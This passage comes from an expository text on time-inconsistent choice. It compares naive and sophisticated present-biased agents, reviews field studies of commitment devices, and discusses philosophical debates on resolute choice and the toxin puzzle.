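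Now suppose there is no report, but the agent has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. The naive agent plans to save the coupon for the Depp film in the fourth week, which it values at 6.5, compared with 3 for using the coupon in the first week and 5 in the second. In the third week, however, the great film is worth 8 and the Depp film still only 6.5, so the agent uses the coupon then.

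A sophisticated agent reasons back from the fourth week in both cases.

| Week | Writing the report | Using the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Has to write it and lose 13 | Uses it and gets 13 |
| 3 | Lose 8 now, or 13 in week 4 (feels like 6.5): would wait | Get 8 now, or 13 in week 4 (feels like 6.5): would use it |
| 2 | Lose 5 now, or 13 in week 4 (feels like 6.5): writes it | Get 5 now, or 8 in week 3 (feels like 4): would use it |
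| 1 | Lose 3 now, or 5 in week 2 (feels like 2.5): waits | Get 3 now, or 5 in week 2 (feels like 2.5): uses it |

It therefore writes the report in the second week at a cost of 5, much less than the naive agent's 13. But it uses the coupon on the mediocre film and gets 3, whereas the naive agent got 8.

In both cases, foresight makes waiting less attractive, because the agent knows that its later selves won't do what it would like. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in problems of this kind, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. This pessimism counteracts the temptation to delay a chore but adds to the temptation to take a treat too soon. The plan to save the coupon unravels from the last week back to the first, as the farmer's co-operation with his neighbour would have done over ten years.

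The agent's taste for the present doesn't justify choosing the mediocre film, because even in the first week it values the great film at 4 and the mediocre one at only 3. It would gladly commit to seeing either of the last two films if it could. Since it can't, it correctly predicts that it would use the coupon in week 2, and it is right to prefer 3 now to 5 then.

Even a weak bias can do great harm. Suppose an agent gives later effort and rewards 95% of the weight it gives immediate ones, and a chore takes 5% more effort each week for a year. Putting it off for one more week always seems slightly better (0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975), so a naive agent waits until week 52, when the chore takes about twelve times the original effort. A sophisticated agent does it in week 2. If the agent instead has a reward that grows by 5% a week, the naive agent waits until week 51 and gets more than eleven times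 its starting value, while the sophisticated agent takes it in week 1.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the costs are immediate, foresight never makes the outcome worse as judged by the agent's long-run preferences, which give every week equal weight. They find no such general rule when the rewards are immediate. A sophisticated agent may take a modest treat early and so avoid a later one that is very tempting but has even larger delayed costs.

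Foresight can also make a procrastinator do a chore too early. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss that day's sport on television. The paper will be worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday, and the sport on the three days is worth 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is the best day overall (18 − 8 = 10). But a sophisticated agent with the same bias as before knows that on Saturday it would put the paper off until Sunday, for a total of only 5, so it writes a worse paper on Friday, for a total of 9.

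### Does learning help?

A naive agent that faces the same problem repeatedly may notice that it doesn't keep to its plans. Hu and Zhou propose a procedure for this kind of learning. In each round the agent assumes that its later selves will behave as they did in the round before, and chooses its best response. They prove that this eventually turns naive choice into sophisticated choice, and with four weeks it takes at most two rounds. Applied to the films, the procedure gives these results:

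| Rounds of learning | Cost of writing the report | Value of the film the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 8 |
| One | 3 | 5 |
| Two | 5 | 3 |

After one round, the agent remembers missing the best film and writes the report immediately. It then realises that it would write the report in week 2 if it had to, so it can safely wait a week. It therefore does best on the report after the first round, before it realises this. With the coupon, each round of learning makes it worse off.

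If a government warns people about their own impatience to get them to save more, they might save less instead. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) find that the effect depends on a number θ (theta), which measures how much someone dislikes uneven consumption over time. In their basic model, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share of its wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1, a smaller share if θ is below 1, and the same share if θ is 1. Suppose an agent spreads its wealth over three periods and gives all later utility half weight. With θ = 2, a naive agent saves 58.6% in the first period and a sophisticated one 58.9%. With θ = ½, the figures are 33.3% and 31.0%.

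An agent that expects its next self to overspend has a reason to save less, because part of the money will go on things it doesn't want. But it also has a reason to save more, because its last self will otherwise be poor. When Groneck and colleagues add uncertain wages or limits on borrowing, the simple rule no longer holds.

### What foresight costs

In the small tree with values of 8, 5 and 3, the sophisticated agent settles for 5 although 8 was available. At the start, it would pay up to 3 to have option Y removed. If the price were 1, it would end up with 7. The fee only protects the agent from its own later choice, like the dollar that Rory pays for his contract.

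An agent that sets itself a penalty for taking the smaller reward can end up worse off if the penalty is too low. The agent that can have 6 on day one or 10 on day two, and halves everything later than today, values the 10 at 5 on day one. It will therefore wait only if the penalty for taking the 6 is more than 1. If it knows that it has present bias but thinks it counts later rewards at 58% rather than 50%, it expects to value the 10 at 5.8 and decides that a penalty of 0.25 is enough. On day one, it compares 5.75 with 5 and takes the smaller reward, ending up with 5.75 after the penalty. A completely naive agent would have got the full 6, because it wouldn't have set a penalty.

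Foresight can also lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose someone with the same bias can smoke a cigar tomorrow. The pleasure is worth 4, and the later harm is either 20 or 6, with equal probability. Tonight she wants to abstain in either case, since even the smaller harm exceeds the pleasure. Without more information, she will abstain, because tomorrow she will compare 4 with 6.5, half the average harm. A doctor offers her a free test that would show which harm she faces. If the harm is 20, she will still abstain, but if it is 6, she will compare 4 with 3 and smoke. Tonight she wants to abstain, and the test could only change her choice to smoking, so she turns it down.

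An agent in a market may still need foresight to protect itself from other people. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models sellers who design contracts for several types of customer. Dynamically consistent and sophisticated customers break even, and only the naive ones lose.

Binding oneself is also risky because events may not go as the agent expected when it committed itself, especially over a long period. Lesmana and Pun (2021) make this point in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*. They therefore prefer consistent planning for a program that learns while acting on someone's behalf, because such a program should be able to revise its plan. Strotz made the same point about uncertainty. However, consistent planning can still lead to the losses in the coupon example.

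### When other people can predict the agent

Foresight doesn't solve the problem for the farmer who wants help with his harvest, because he already predicts his own behaviour correctly. The same is true of the government that can't keep inflation low, and of Alex in the money pump that works despite foresight.

Precommitment can help the farmer, provided the neighbour sees it before he decides. Hancart (2025) explains in *The (No) Value of Commitment* that economists generally expect the power to commit to be valuable, because an agent can always commit to what it would have done anyway. But Hancart also finds that this power adds nothing when one side sets a rule, the other responds with one of finitely many strategies, and small changes to the rule never make the first side's payoff jump.

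The farmer's payoff does jump. Suppose he could commit to returning the help with probability q. If the neighbour helps, he can expect

8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q

and this reaches the 5 he gets by working alone when q is ½. Just below that point the farmer harvests alone and gets 5. Just above it the neighbour comes, and the farmer gets about 9, the average of 8 and 10. His best commitment is therefore to let something close to a fair coin decide whether he helps, which is even better for him than a firm promise.

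But the farmer needs someone else to enforce the commitment. Without a lawyer to hold his deposit, his resolution to toss a coin next week is no more credible than his resolution to help. In the toxin puzzle the billionaire forbids all such arrangements, and in Newcomb's problem they come too late once the predictor has filled the boxes.

### Do people bind themselves?

If people foresee their own inconsistency, some of them should want devices that restrict their choices, even if those devices offer no other benefit. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, ran an early field experiment on this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one but locked up deposits until the client reached a date or savings goal they had set. 202 clients (28.4%) opened one. Women whose survey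 answers showed more impatience about the near future than the distant future were more likely to do so.

After a year, the clients offered the account had increased their savings by 81 percentage points more than a control group had. This was a modest 411 pesos, or about $8, per client, though the average includes everyone who turned the account down. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that only about half of the clients had put money into the account by then.

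*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that the take-up of commitment devices shows that a good number of people are sophisticated. In the study, 1,248 members of an American gym chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym a certain number of times over the next four weeks. Someone with no self-control problem has no reason to accept the condition, but 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

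Carrera and colleagues then offered the same people $80 if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who chose a contract to go more often also chose one to go less often, which makes no sense as a strategy for self-control. The researchers think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. When they told some members their actual gym attendance, and that members tend to overestimate it, demand for the contracts to go more often fell. If people were using the contracts to bind themselves, as Ulysses used the ropes, better foresight should have raised demand.

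The contracts did increase attendance, by an average of 3.51 visits among members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition. But a person who misses the target loses $80, and Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who chose the contracts were worse off on average, by $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 for the three targets. These estimates rely on a model of the members' long-run preferences, so they are less certain than the attendance records. In that model, people count later benefits at 55% of their value but believe they will count them at 84%, which is the kind of mistake that leads an agent to set its penalty too low.

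The economist Anett John found signs of the same mistake in another Philippine experiment, with 913 people. Clients who accepted the offer chose their own savings plan and penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests they had chosen penalties too weak to change their behaviour.

Some people who would benefit from commitment don't want it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4,500 pawnshop customers in Mexico City. An ordinary pawn loan there lets borrowers repay whenever they like within three months, but those who don't repay in full by then lose their gold and everything they have paid. The researchers gave some borrowers this loan, required others to pay in three monthly instalments with a small fee for late payment, and let a third group choose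 between the two.

Compulsory instalments cut the cost of borrowing by 19% and the chance of default by 17.5%. Only 11% of the borrowers who had a choice took them. That is at the bottom of the range in fourteen earlier studies of penalty contracts, which had an average take-up of 22%. When instalments were compulsory, the borrowers who would have refused them saved at least as much as the average borrower. Ordinary impatience doesn't explain the refusals, since borrowers would have needed discount rates of over 1,000% to prefer the flexible loan.

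DiTraglia and colleagues suspect overconfidence. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92% on average, but 44% of the ordinary loans ended in default. The evidence is incomplete, because neither overconfidence nor present bias, as measured in the survey, predicted who chose instalments. DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 study of American payday loans by Hunt Allcott and others. Those borrowers predicted their future borrowing fairly accurately and wanted help to avoid it, but the help did less than they expected.

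Low demand for special contracts may also mean that people already have enough commitment or value their freedom more. *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts* (Afzal, D'Adda and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the regular payments in standard contracts already give the average microfinance client enough commitment. In a privacy experiment, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) found that 10% of participants would pay to settle a choice in advance, while 14.4% would pay to leave it open.

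Sellers may have little reason to offer commitment even to people who need it. No other pawnshop in Mexico City had a contract like the one in the experiment. On a typical loan, a lender there makes 43% of the amount lent if the borrower defaults, and 22.5% if the borrower repays in full on the last day.

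## Is it rational to carry out a plan once breaking it would pay?

Ropes, deposits and locked savings accounts all cost something. The farmer could save the lawyer's fee by simply returning his neighbour's help, and Rory could save his dollar by gambling as he had planned. McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman have each defended some version of the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when breaking it would bring a better result, but they give different reasons and disagree about which plans an agent should keep.

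### A bargain between earlier and later selves

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, objects that under the standard theory a rule can never be more than a "maxim" for choice, so people who would all gain from treating rules as real constraints have to accept a second-best outcome. He proposes resolute choice as the remedy for a single agent.

Like the economists who study consistent planning, McClennen pictures the agent as a series of selves, but he sees resolute choice as a bargain between them. He thinks an agent can keep a resolution only if both the self that makes the plan and the self that carries it out do better than they would under sophisticated choice.

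The small tree with a changed ranking meets this condition. A sophisticated agent stops there, but an agent that goes on and resolutely takes X gets an outcome it prefers to stopping under both its rankings.

If the second ranking put X below stopping, the earlier self would gain from the resolution and the later self would lose, so there would be no bargain. The potential addict may be in this position. He wants to try the drug and then quit, but once addicted he may wish he had never started rather than go through with quitting.

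Rory meets the condition only if someone offers him the dollar contract. A sophisticated Rory would then sign it, but at 9.05 he would rather be gambling and still have the dollar, so being resolute would suit him at both 8.55 and 9.05. Without the offer, a sophisticated Rory takes the million at 9.05, which he then prefers to the gamble, so being resolute would suit him only at 8.55. It seems odd that whether he should gamble could depend on being offered a contract that he doesn't sign.

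Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, points out another gap. Sometimes two different plans would both be better than sophisticated choice for every self, and the condition doesn't say which to adopt. Suppose an agent has three chances to stop, and its ranking changes at the second and then changes back. Higher numbers are better:

| Outcome | Value at the first and third choice points | Value at the second |
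|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first | 2 | 1 |
| Stop at the second | 1 | 3 |
| Stop at the third | 4 | 2 |
| Never stop | 3 | 4 |

A sophisticated agent would stop at the third choice point. Foreseeing this, it would stop at the second (3 rather than 2), and foreseeing that, it stops at the first (2 rather than 1). Stopping at the third point or never stopping would be better by both rankings, but the rankings differ on which of those two is better. Lotito suggests that the agent's selves would have to bargain over which to choose. Surprisingly, a naive agent does better than the sophisticated one by both rankings. It goes on twice, aiming at a different outcome each time, and then stops at the third point.

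### Does the later self have a reason to comply?

Suppose the agent in the small tree has gone on. It can no longer stop, so it has already received the benefit of the bargain, and it must now choose between X and Y. It prefers Y. Its gain from the bargain doesn't show that it has a reason to do its part, just as the farmer's harvest doesn't give him a reason to go and help.

According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen later also argued that planning saves scarce resources that the agent values both when it plans and when it acts, and that conflict between the earlier and later selves harms both. This gives the later self its own reason to carry out the plan, though perhaps a weak one. If the later self ranks Y far above X, the harm from some inner conflict may not outweigh the gain from choosing Y. Piper thinks resolute choice can be justified even without such benefits,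 a conclusion McClennen resists.

Thoma argues that the comparison with a bargain fails however we think of the selves. If they are like separate people, the television viewer who wants a second episode never agreed to stop after one, because she wasn't there when her earlier self decided. Thoma compares her to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has done the rest, though the two never discussed it. Even if the farmer knows that his neighbour expected help in return, he doesn't fail to pursue his own ends by giving none.

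If the selves are instead one person at different times, then the viewer has changed her mind, and nobody needs to honour a bargain with someone who no longer wants it. If the neighbour came to dislike the farmer and decided to harvest alone, it would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. McClennen needs selves that are close enough to treat each other's resolutions as their own, but not so close that a new preference replaces the old one, and Thoma doesn't see how they could be both.

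### Gauthier's rule for keeping commitments

Gauthier defends carrying out the plan without relying on separate selves, by evaluating ways of deliberating rather than single actions. In his 1994 account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the actions it recommends and those it makes possible. Straightforward maximising fails this test in the harvest case because a farmer who uses it loses his neighbour's help.

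Gauthier concludes that an agent should honour a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than if it had made no commitment. When the neighbour's crops are ready, the farmer compares the 8 he gets by helping with the 5 he would have got by harvesting alone. He helps, although staying at home would bring him 10. Gauthier leaves the 10 out of the comparison because staying at home is incompatible with the intention the farmer needed to give his assurance. If helping had turned out to leave him with only 4, Gauthier would call the assurance foolish, and the farmer would be free to break it.

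Gauthier calls an agent that keeps advantageous commitments a constrained maximiser. Such an agent could also stop the unravelling that ruins the farmer's reputation over ten years. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that a constrained maximiser will cooperate even in the last round, provided it expects the other party to be one too. The argument for withholding help in the ninth year relies on there being none in the tenth, so it fails if help in the tenth is assured.

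By the same rule, the agent in the toxin puzzle should drink. She ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier responds to people who find this mad by imagining that she could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. She would surely accept this for a million dollars, so he says it must be better still to decide to drink and sleep normally.

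Nobody disputes that she would prefer that if she could do it. But the comparison doesn't show that it is rational to choose to make herself ill when the money is already hers. She has to make that choice if she isn't strapped to the couch, whereas with the straps on she has nothing to decide at eight o'clock.

### Why threats are different from assurances

A commitment can also be a threat. Gauthier's example is another dispute between farmers. Two neighbours have always shared the maintenance of a lane. One decides to stop, reasoning that the other needs the lane and so will maintain it alone. The other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin.

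Gauthier ranks the outcomes but gives no numbers, so suppose that sharing the work is worth 8 to the farmer who makes the threat, maintaining the lane alone is worth 5, and having no usable lane is worth 2. If the threat works, he gets 8 and never has to carry it out. If it fails, he has to decide whether to do so.

| | Returning the neighbour's help | Letting the lane fall into ruin |
|---|---|---|
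| If he had made no commitment | 5 | 5 |
| If he keeps the commitment | 8 | 2 |
| If he breaks it | 10 | 5 |

In both cases, the agent would do at least as well by breaking his word as by keeping it. But giving the assurance and honouring it still leaves him better off than if he had said nothing, while carrying out a failed threat leaves him worse off. Under Gauthier's rule, he should therefore honour the assurance but not carry out the threat. Since he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat, and a neighbour who can judge sincerity will ignore it.

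Gauthier had changed his mind. In 1984 he defended nuclear deterrence on the principle that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. In the version that MacIntosh describes, the leader of a superpower wants above all to minimise harm, and she can hope to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating only adds to the harm. Under the 1984 theory, she should still retaliate, as long as the threat was worth the risk when she made it.

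By 1994 Gauthier thought this ignored something the leader has learned. When a threat fails, she finds out that making it was a mistake, however reasonable it seemed at the time. Carrying it out would mean continuing a course of action that she now knows has made things worse. The farmer learns nothing of the kind when it's his turn to help, because he has to act only once his assurance has worked.

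### Assurances that depend on luck

The trouble with this argument is that it also rules out some assurances that seem perfectly sensible. In Gauthier's example, there is an 80% chance that exchanging help will be worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance that it will be worth 0. Harvesting alone is worth 5. If he gives his assurance and keeps it whatever happens, he can expect

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

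which is better than 5. But he will find out whether he is lucky before it's his turn to help. If he isn't, helping will leave him with 0, and he would have had 5 if he had never given his word. The rule then tells him not to help.

The farmer can sincerely offer only to return the help if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 by working alone. This offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who turns it down. The farmer is left with 5 because he can't commit to a gamble that would benefit them both.

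Gauthier tries to solve this by comparing policies instead of single commitments. Suppose the farmer has a policy of giving such assurances and keeping them. Seven of his first nine assurances turned out well, but he is unlucky on the tenth. If he keeps his word, the ten harvests will have brought him 7 × 8, or 56, compared with 50 without the policy. He is still better off with the policy, so he should help. If the bad luck had come at the beginning, he would have had to rely on the gains he still expected from the policy.

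Policies also make some threats rational again. A firm may retaliate against a competitor's price cut even when that retaliation loses money, because the policy as a whole is profitable. But Gauthier says an agent can't sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring disaster on the agent if it failed, because no policy could make up for the loss. He accepts that such a threat might have saved the agent, and that his theory therefore doesn't always let an agent's life go as well as possible. He thinks no theory could do this from every point in time, because an agent's reasonable expectations change as events unfold.

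MacIntosh finds the line between assurances and threats hard to defend. The farmer who returns the help knowingly gives up 2 that he could have had, and the leader who retaliates knowingly makes things worse than they need be. The farmer is still better off than if he had said nothing. But MacIntosh thinks that if it is puzzling for a rational agent to give up an advantage, the size of the loss makes only a difference of degree. A leader who refuses to threaten also accepts a likely catastrophe to avoid an unlikely one.

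His more basic objection, which he calls the reversion problem, also applies to the harvest. Gauthier tells the farmer to form whichever intention will leave him better off. Before the neighbour helps, that is the intention to return the help, but afterwards it is the intention to stay at home. The farmer's desires haven't changed, so by the same test he should now drop his commitment, and the neighbour can foresee this. Gauthier replied in correspondence that a farmer whose commitments lapsed like this wouldn't be deliberating in the way that served him best. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that someone who still judges everything by his original desires could deliberate in any other way.

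### Plans, policies and regret

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) defends a more modest kind of resolve. He considers someone who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards. She has a policy of drinking one glass, but every evening she briefly prefers to have a second, just this once.

People have limited time and attention, and they need plans to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later actions. Plans would be useless for this if people reconsidered them at every step. Bratman therefore thinks it is reasonable to presume in favour of a plan already made, even if the agent reconsiders it. The plan puts the burden of proof on the case for changing course, but it doesn't add a new reason for acting.

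A clear preference for something else is normally enough to justify abandoning a plan. Bratman calls sticking to the plan regardless "policy worship", after the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's complaint that some moralists worship rules. He therefore needs to explain why the diner's preference for a second glass isn't enough. He answers that she knows she will regret drinking it. A planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things later, which weakens the authority of a preference she will soon reject.

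Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out this no-regret condition in two parts:

- if the agent sticks to the plan, it will be glad at the end that it did
- if the agent abandons the plan, it will regret this at the end.

The television viewer meets both conditions, because when her break is over she will be glad if she stopped after one episode and sorry if she didn't. The agent in the toxin puzzle fails the second, because if she doesn't drink the toxin, she will have a million dollars, feel well and regret nothing. The farmer won't regret breaking his plan either, since he will be in Florida with his 10.

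| Should the agent follow through? | Straightforward maximiser | Gauthier's 1984 principle | Gauthier's 1994 rule | No-regret condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drink the toxin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carry out a failed threat | No | Yes | Only as part of a worthwhile policy | No |
| Stop after one episode | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bratman's condition fits many people's reactions better than Gauthier's rule does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should resist going up another setting, but no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin. But Bratman's agent doesn't win the million or get the neighbour's help.

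The condition also works only if the agent's later attitudes are a good guide. An addict who never stops preferring the drug will never regret taking it, so the condition gives him no reason to quit. The woman who asks for an epidural during labour may regret it afterwards without having made a mistake. Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided, so he doesn't treat avoiding it as an absolute requirement.

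Bratman also has an argument that doesn't depend on regret. When someone's attitudes conflict, we have to ask which of them represent what the person wants. Bratman thinks that attitudes have the authority to do this largely because they organise the person's thought and action over time. The one-glass policy does so every evening, whereas the wish for a second glass "just this once" governs a single moment, so the policy has the better claim to represent what the diner wants. This argument seems more convincing for a long-standing policy than for a plan made an hour ago that will be carried out only once.

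The philosopher Richard Holton puts the defence earlier, before the agent reconsiders. He thinks temptation usually works by corrupting people's judgement, so that by the time they weigh up the second glass, they sincerely think it's a good idea. On his account, a resolution combines an intention to do something, such as give up smoking, with a second intention not to let the first be deflected.

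*Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman 2016) argues that the second intention is no less vulnerable to temptation than the first. Temptation makes it seem to the smoker that he has a reason to smoke. If he is rational, and the only acceptable way for him to smoke is to reopen his decision, it will also seem to him that he has an equally strong reason to reopen it. Liberman suggests replacing the second intention with a desire not to give up the first, because she thinks a desire can block a temptation that an intention can't.

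### A reason to intend is not a reason to act

Kavka drew the opposite lesson from the toxin puzzle. He held that a reason to intend to drink the toxin is not a reason to drink it. Gauthier's theory has to derive the second reason from the first, and Levy (2009) argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle* that it can't.

Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course of action than doing neither, but in the afternoon the agent chooses only between drinking and not drinking. Gauthier needs to assume that every part of a rational course of action is rational. Yet he judges a course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy sees no reason to judge the drinking differently, and by that standard it's irrational, because not drinking has a better outcome. A rational course of action can then contain an irrational act,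 and an agent who understands this can't form the intention to drink.

She would do better still if she formed the intention, got the money and then changed her mind. Gauthier answers that she can't plan to do this, any more than the farmer can plan to get 10. But Levy is asking what she should do if she somehow wakes up with the money, whether or not she could have chosen to get there.

Levy also considers whether her intention counts as a promise to herself. He doubts that a promise made purely to get rich creates any moral obligation to one's past self. At most, it could create a practical obligation based on her long-term interests, which she now serves best by not drinking the toxin. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) also criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's solutions.

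Gauthier would reply that Levy still judges the act in isolation, an approach Gauthier rejects. He admits that his opponent's view contains no formal contradiction, but he objects that it forces a rational agent to find ways around her own rationality, and he thinks a theory that avoids this is better. Levy is willing to accept that result, so they disagree about whether a theory of rational action is flawed if agents can do badly by following it. Levy seems to be right on the narrower point, because Gauthier shows that the agent would benefit from being someone who drinks but needs a further argument to show that she has a reason to drink.

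### Rule-worship or a change of preference?

Critics can pose a dilemma for a resolute agent. If it would rather break the plan when the time comes to act, but keeps to it anyway, it seems to be worshipping a rule. If it would rather keep to the plan, it is only doing what it prefers, and a straightforward maximiser with the same preferences would do the same.

McClennen accepts the second description. In his 1988 paper he says that a resolute agent never acts against its preferences at the time among the available actions, and that "constrained maximiser" may therefore be a misleading name. At the second choice point, the agent prefers taking X, as the completion of its plan, to taking Y. It would prefer Y only if it considered the two outcomes apart from the plan, and this is where McClennen gives up separability. He knows that preferences that vary with context often look like errors,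 but he argues that they are useful in some situations, and therefore rational to have.

The reversion problem also arises here. Preferring to complete the plan is useful before the agent sets out, because it makes the plan available. At the second choice point, the preference only stops the agent from taking Y. If a preference is rational because it is useful, it's unclear why the agent should keep this one.

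MacIntosh's own solution is more radical. He thinks a rational agent should always do what best satisfies the desires it has when it acts, but should first replace those desires if that would serve them. The farmer should come to care more about keeping his word than about saving himself a week's work. He will then help because he wants to, and his new desires will give him no reason to go back to the old ones. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call this bad faith, but he argues that their view leads to contradictions.

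The proposal solves the farmer's problem, and even by his old ranking he gets 8 rather than 5. The result is more disturbing for threats, because the leader who wanted to minimise harm has to become someone who wants to retaliate. If deterrence fails, she will willingly do what she once most wanted to prevent. It's also doubtful that people can change their desires whenever it would benefit them. Kavka argued that we can't form intentions at will, and desires seem no easier to control.

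Bratman has moved towards a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he now suggests that when rationality favours keeping to a plan, the agent may be under "rational pressure" to change its preferences to fit the plan. If it does, it can keep to the plan without acting against its preferences. This is fairly plausible for the diner, since she prefers to stop at one glass for most of the day.

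### Thoma's dilemma about shifting standards

Gauthier's rule seems to work for the television viewer. If she had made no resolution, she would have foreseen giving in and watched nothing. After the first episode, she still prefers one episode to none, so keeping the resolution leaves her better off than making none, and she should turn the television off. The rule gives the same answer in the small tree, where the agent prefers X to stopping.

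Thoma argues that this success is an illusion. The farmer ranks the outcomes the same way throughout, so we can say whether a way of deliberating serves him well. But the viewer's ranking changes, so if her current preferences set the standard, the best way of deliberating changes too. When she has to resist, she no longer thinks resisting is the best strategy.

In 1997, Gauthier tried to avoid this problem by appealing to the viewer's preferences about later days. Even while she wants a second episode today, she may want to stop after one tomorrow. He called these distant preferences "vanishing point" preferences and argued that the best way of deliberating would follow them every day. Thoma replies that the tempted viewer would prefer a strategy that follows them every day except today. Ruling out that exception requires a commitment to treat similar days alike, and pursuing her own ends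 doesn't require that commitment.

Thoma argues that the defences of resolve either fail or are redundant if we judge the viewer by her underlying concerns instead. If those concerns change along with her preferences, the same problem arises again. If they don't change, turning the television off is the best way to get what she wants, and she doesn't need a theory of resolute choice to justify it.

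Thoma allows one exception, in which the viewer's underlying concerns are stable but not precise enough to settle whether one episode is better than two. Both of her rankings would then be reasonable throughout. If she shifts from one to the other, she may end up watching nothing, which both rankings place below a single episode. Deliberating in a way that keeps her to one ranking would protect her from this, much as Petersen's rule protects an agent with incomplete preferences. Thoma thinks this exception fits only some real temptations.

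It may be more common than that. Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, looks at cases in which a person's unrestrained choices together serve that person's own concerns badly, as can happen when two people each pursue their own advantage. Her later idea that people appraise outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, as well as ranking them, offers a way out of Thoma's dilemma. The self-torturer can find agony unacceptable throughout, so his standard doesn't shift. But he can't use that standard to work out where to stop, because each setting is so close to the next. A plan to stop at 50 can settle where he stops, so the plan isn't redundant.

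As Tenenbaum and Raffman point out, the self-torturer could also stop at that setting without a plan, but a plan at least gives him a particular week in which to refuse the next increase. Neither answer helps with the toxin puzzle. The agent's concerns there are stable and precise, and by the afternoon they all count against drinking the toxin.

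## Does the fault lie in the agent or in the decision rule?

When a maximiser ends up worse off than it needed to be, the result alone doesn't show what went wrong. Philosophers have given five kinds of answer, and some of them give different answers for different cases:

- The agent has preferences that it shouldn't have. Gustafsson says this about Alex, who pays to get his own computer back, and supporters of Hammond's theorem can say it about Rory.
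- The agent follows a bad rule. Gauthier says this about the farmer who harvests alone.
- The rule is a good one, but the agent's circumstances reward people for being irrational. This is how Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains cases like the farmer's.
- The preferences and the rule are both in order, and the agent only lacks the power to bind itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say this about Eve.
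- There is no fault, because people are rational or irrational only at a particular moment, and the agent was rational at each one.

### Gauthier's argument against the rule

The most direct attack on straightforward maximising is Gauthier's. His argument has six steps:

1. An agent's reasons depend on its aim. Suppose the aim is that its life should go as well as possible.
2. Under the straightforward rule, the agent has most reason to take whichever action gives its life the best prospects from then on.
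3. In some situations, the agent can foresee that reasoning this way will serve its aim worse than another way of deliberating would. The farmer who follows the rule gets 5, and a farmer who returns his neighbour's help gets 8.
4. A way of deliberating is rational only if using it serves the aim as well as possible, counting both the actions it recommends and the actions it makes possible.
5. In these situations, the straightforward rule is therefore not a rational way to deliberate.
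6. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. So the farmer has most reason to help, and the rule misdescribes his reasons.

A defender of the rule can accept the first three steps and reject step 4. Gauthier imagines an opponent who does this, and suggests that this might be Parfit. The opponent thinks that returning the help is not rational, but that the farmer should convince himself it is so that he can give a sincere assurance.

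Gauthier thinks this is strange advice because the opponent gives it even to people who reason perfectly, warning them that reaching the right answer could harm them. The advice would be less puzzling if it were only for people who reason slowly or badly, since they often do better with rules of thumb.

In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek suspects that the position attracts people because they compare actions with beliefs. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone reached it, but we think it is rational if good methods of inquiry support it, and methods are good if they tend to lead to the truth. Someone can still benefit from a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Verbeek gives the example of a Russian under Stalin who would be safer if he believed everything the Communist Party said, though this wouldn't make the belief rational.

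The opponent judges actions as they judge beliefs, with success in place of truth. An action succeeds if, at the time, it gives the agent's life the best prospects from then on. Returning the neighbour's help fails this test. It may be useful to be someone who returns help, just as it may be useful to believe the Party, but returning the help would still be irrational.

Gauthier denies that success has this role and points to a difference between the two cases. The Russian can see that an unsupported belief would make his life better, but nobody can see, when acting, both that an action will make their life go better and that methods aimed at success count against it.

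Gauthier's main point is that the agent wants its life to go well, and what matters for that is the overall effect of deliberating in one way rather than another. He concludes that we should first work out which way of deliberating best serves this aim, and then call an action rational if that way of deliberating supports it. We judge methods of forming beliefs by whether the individual beliefs are true, but Gauthier sees no similar standard for single actions by which we could judge ways of deliberating.

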